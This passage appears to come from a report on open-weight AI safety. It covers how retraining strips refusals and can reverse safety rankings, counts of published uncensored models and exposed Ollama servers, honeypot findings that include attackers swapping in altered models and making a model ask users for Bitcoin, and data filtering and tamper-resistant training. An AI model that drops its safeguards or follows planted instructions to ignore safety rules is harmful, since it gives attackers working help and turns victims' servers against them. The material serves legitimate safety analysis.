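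Once an attacker has removed a model's refusals, its danger depends on its capability, which can reverse a safety ranking. Suppose model A complies with 1% of harmful requests and has the skill to carry out 60% of them, while model B complies with 44% and has the skill for 20%. If compliance and skill are independent, A gives working help with 0.6% of requests and B with 8.8%. If an attacker retrains both models to comply every time, A gives working help with 60% and B with 20%. A test using prompts alone would have ranked A as much safer to release, although A would be three times as useful to an attacker who retrained it.

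Prompt tests still matter for open-weight models, because many people use the models unaltered and a casual user may give up after a refusal. But for the worst misuse, a developer needs tests like OpenAI's, which are designed to measure how capable the model could become.

### What outsiders can still observe

Researchers can't see how people use downloaded models in private, but they can count the altered models that some people publish. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports a search of Hugging Face covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The search found 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of those models, an average of 2.4 each. Someone who wants an altered model therefore doesn't need to know how to make one. Deleting an original would leave its copies available, some of them on other sites.

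The search found models mainly by keyword, so it would have missed any whose makers didn't advertise the change. It also counted available models but didn't measure how much they were used. To get a rough idea of use, 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that used or recommended such models. It found 1,643 projects and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. The rest could have served harmful or legitimate purposes.

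Other researchers look for the computers that run these models. Many use Ollama, free software that normally accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, often without a password. Security researchers at SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, 48% of them offered models that could use tools. At least 201 had standing instructions to ignore safety rules, but the scan could retrieve only some servers' instructions.

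The total overstates how many servers are open at any one time. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the servers only once, and about 23,000 of them accounted for most of the observations. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) gives a higher figure, 320,102 services, because it covered 15 kinds of server software. None of these scans can count models on machines that are closed to the internet, where a careful attacker would run one.

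An open server can also harm its owner, because strangers can use it to write spam at the owner's expense or ask a model that can read private files what is in them. To see who tries this, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026, *OllamaDrama*) set up four decoys that imitated Ollama servers but ran no model. From 29 June to 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses, about 870 per decoy per day.

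About 79% of the requests only queried which models or software version the server had, so most of the traffic was not an attack. A single address sent 63,690 requests, or 22% of the total. Some visitors tried to read stored passwords, install programs that mine cryptocurrency, or replace a model with an altered one of the same name. One group tried to make the model ask its users for Bitcoin.

Only 19 of about 56,000 prompts sent to the decoys asked for plainly harmful content, such as instructions for making drugs. This is weak evidence that few people want such help, because anyone looking for a useful model would soon have left the decoys, which could give only simple prepared answers. People with their own copy of a model also have no reason to use a stranger's server. Decoys are better for studying how attackers treat exposed servers than what people do with open-weight models.

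### How openness helps testing

Outsiders can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. They can examine its internal activity, run it as often as they can afford and keep the same version for years. Backdoor scanners need the weights, as does the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used to estimate rare failures. CAISI checked its installation of GLM-5.2 by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Testers with their own copy also avoid the risk that the developer will mistake them for distillers and quietly give them worse answers.

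Research on open models can help closed models too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says in its November update that developers of closed models frequently adopt safety techniques first developed on open ones. OpenAI also chose not to penalise bad thoughts in the gpt-oss models' written reasoning during training, partly so that researchers could study whether reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Security teams can also run an open-weight model on their own network to examine confidential code without sending it to another company.

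UK AISI warns about the permanent risks of release but relies on open weights for some of its own safety research. Casper and colleagues want developers to publish their methods and test results too, because outsiders can't tell from the weights alone, for example, how much data a developer filtered out before training. Openness helps more with finding flaws than with repairing them, since a fix reaches only users who install it.

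### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents about it from the training data. Someone who downloads a model can fairly easily retrain it to stop refusing requests, but they have to teach it missing knowledge from scratch. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological dangers and made that knowledge harder to restore. In one study, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

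OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company filtered out harmful material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut. The cut may have been too small, since a model can still learn a great deal from half of a large dataset. Filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole scientific field, and it does little to prevent general behaviour such as abusive language. It may not suit cybersecurity at all, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A model that can search the web may also find what the developer removed.

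Another approach trains the model so that later harmful retraining works badly. Let *H* be the harmful ability of a model after an attacker has retrained it by method *A*. The developer looks for weights θ that keep *H* low against the worst method an attacker with budget *B* could use:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\mathrm{cost}(A)\le B} H(A(\theta))$$

The model must also remain useful for ordinary work. As with prompt injection, a developer's tests may miss the worst attack. *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes a defence that deceives attackers, and cites independent researchers who broke two earlier defences of this kind in 2026.

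Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive. Sharing the retrained model weakens even that protection. If removing a safeguard costs $50,000 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is $5 per user. With a closed model, the developer can at least try to block a jailbreak after it spreads.

These limits make the decision to release a model more important. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones on cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

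| Ability in a given area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest downloadable model | Standard procedures |
| At or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed ones | Risk analysis, protective measures, tests without external filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| At or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and an analysis showing that the model stays safely below critical danger levels |

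The lowest tier allows a model to come close to whatever is already available, so it relies on earlier releases having been safe. As ChinaTechNews describes it, the test without filters removes the protections around the model but does not retrain it for harm, so it is less demanding than OpenAI's 2025 testing. The policy also uses expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analyses for the highest tier.

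Governments have so far done little to fill this gap. Reviewing an open-weight model after its release would be too late, but Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the US government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models exempts American companies' open-weight models.
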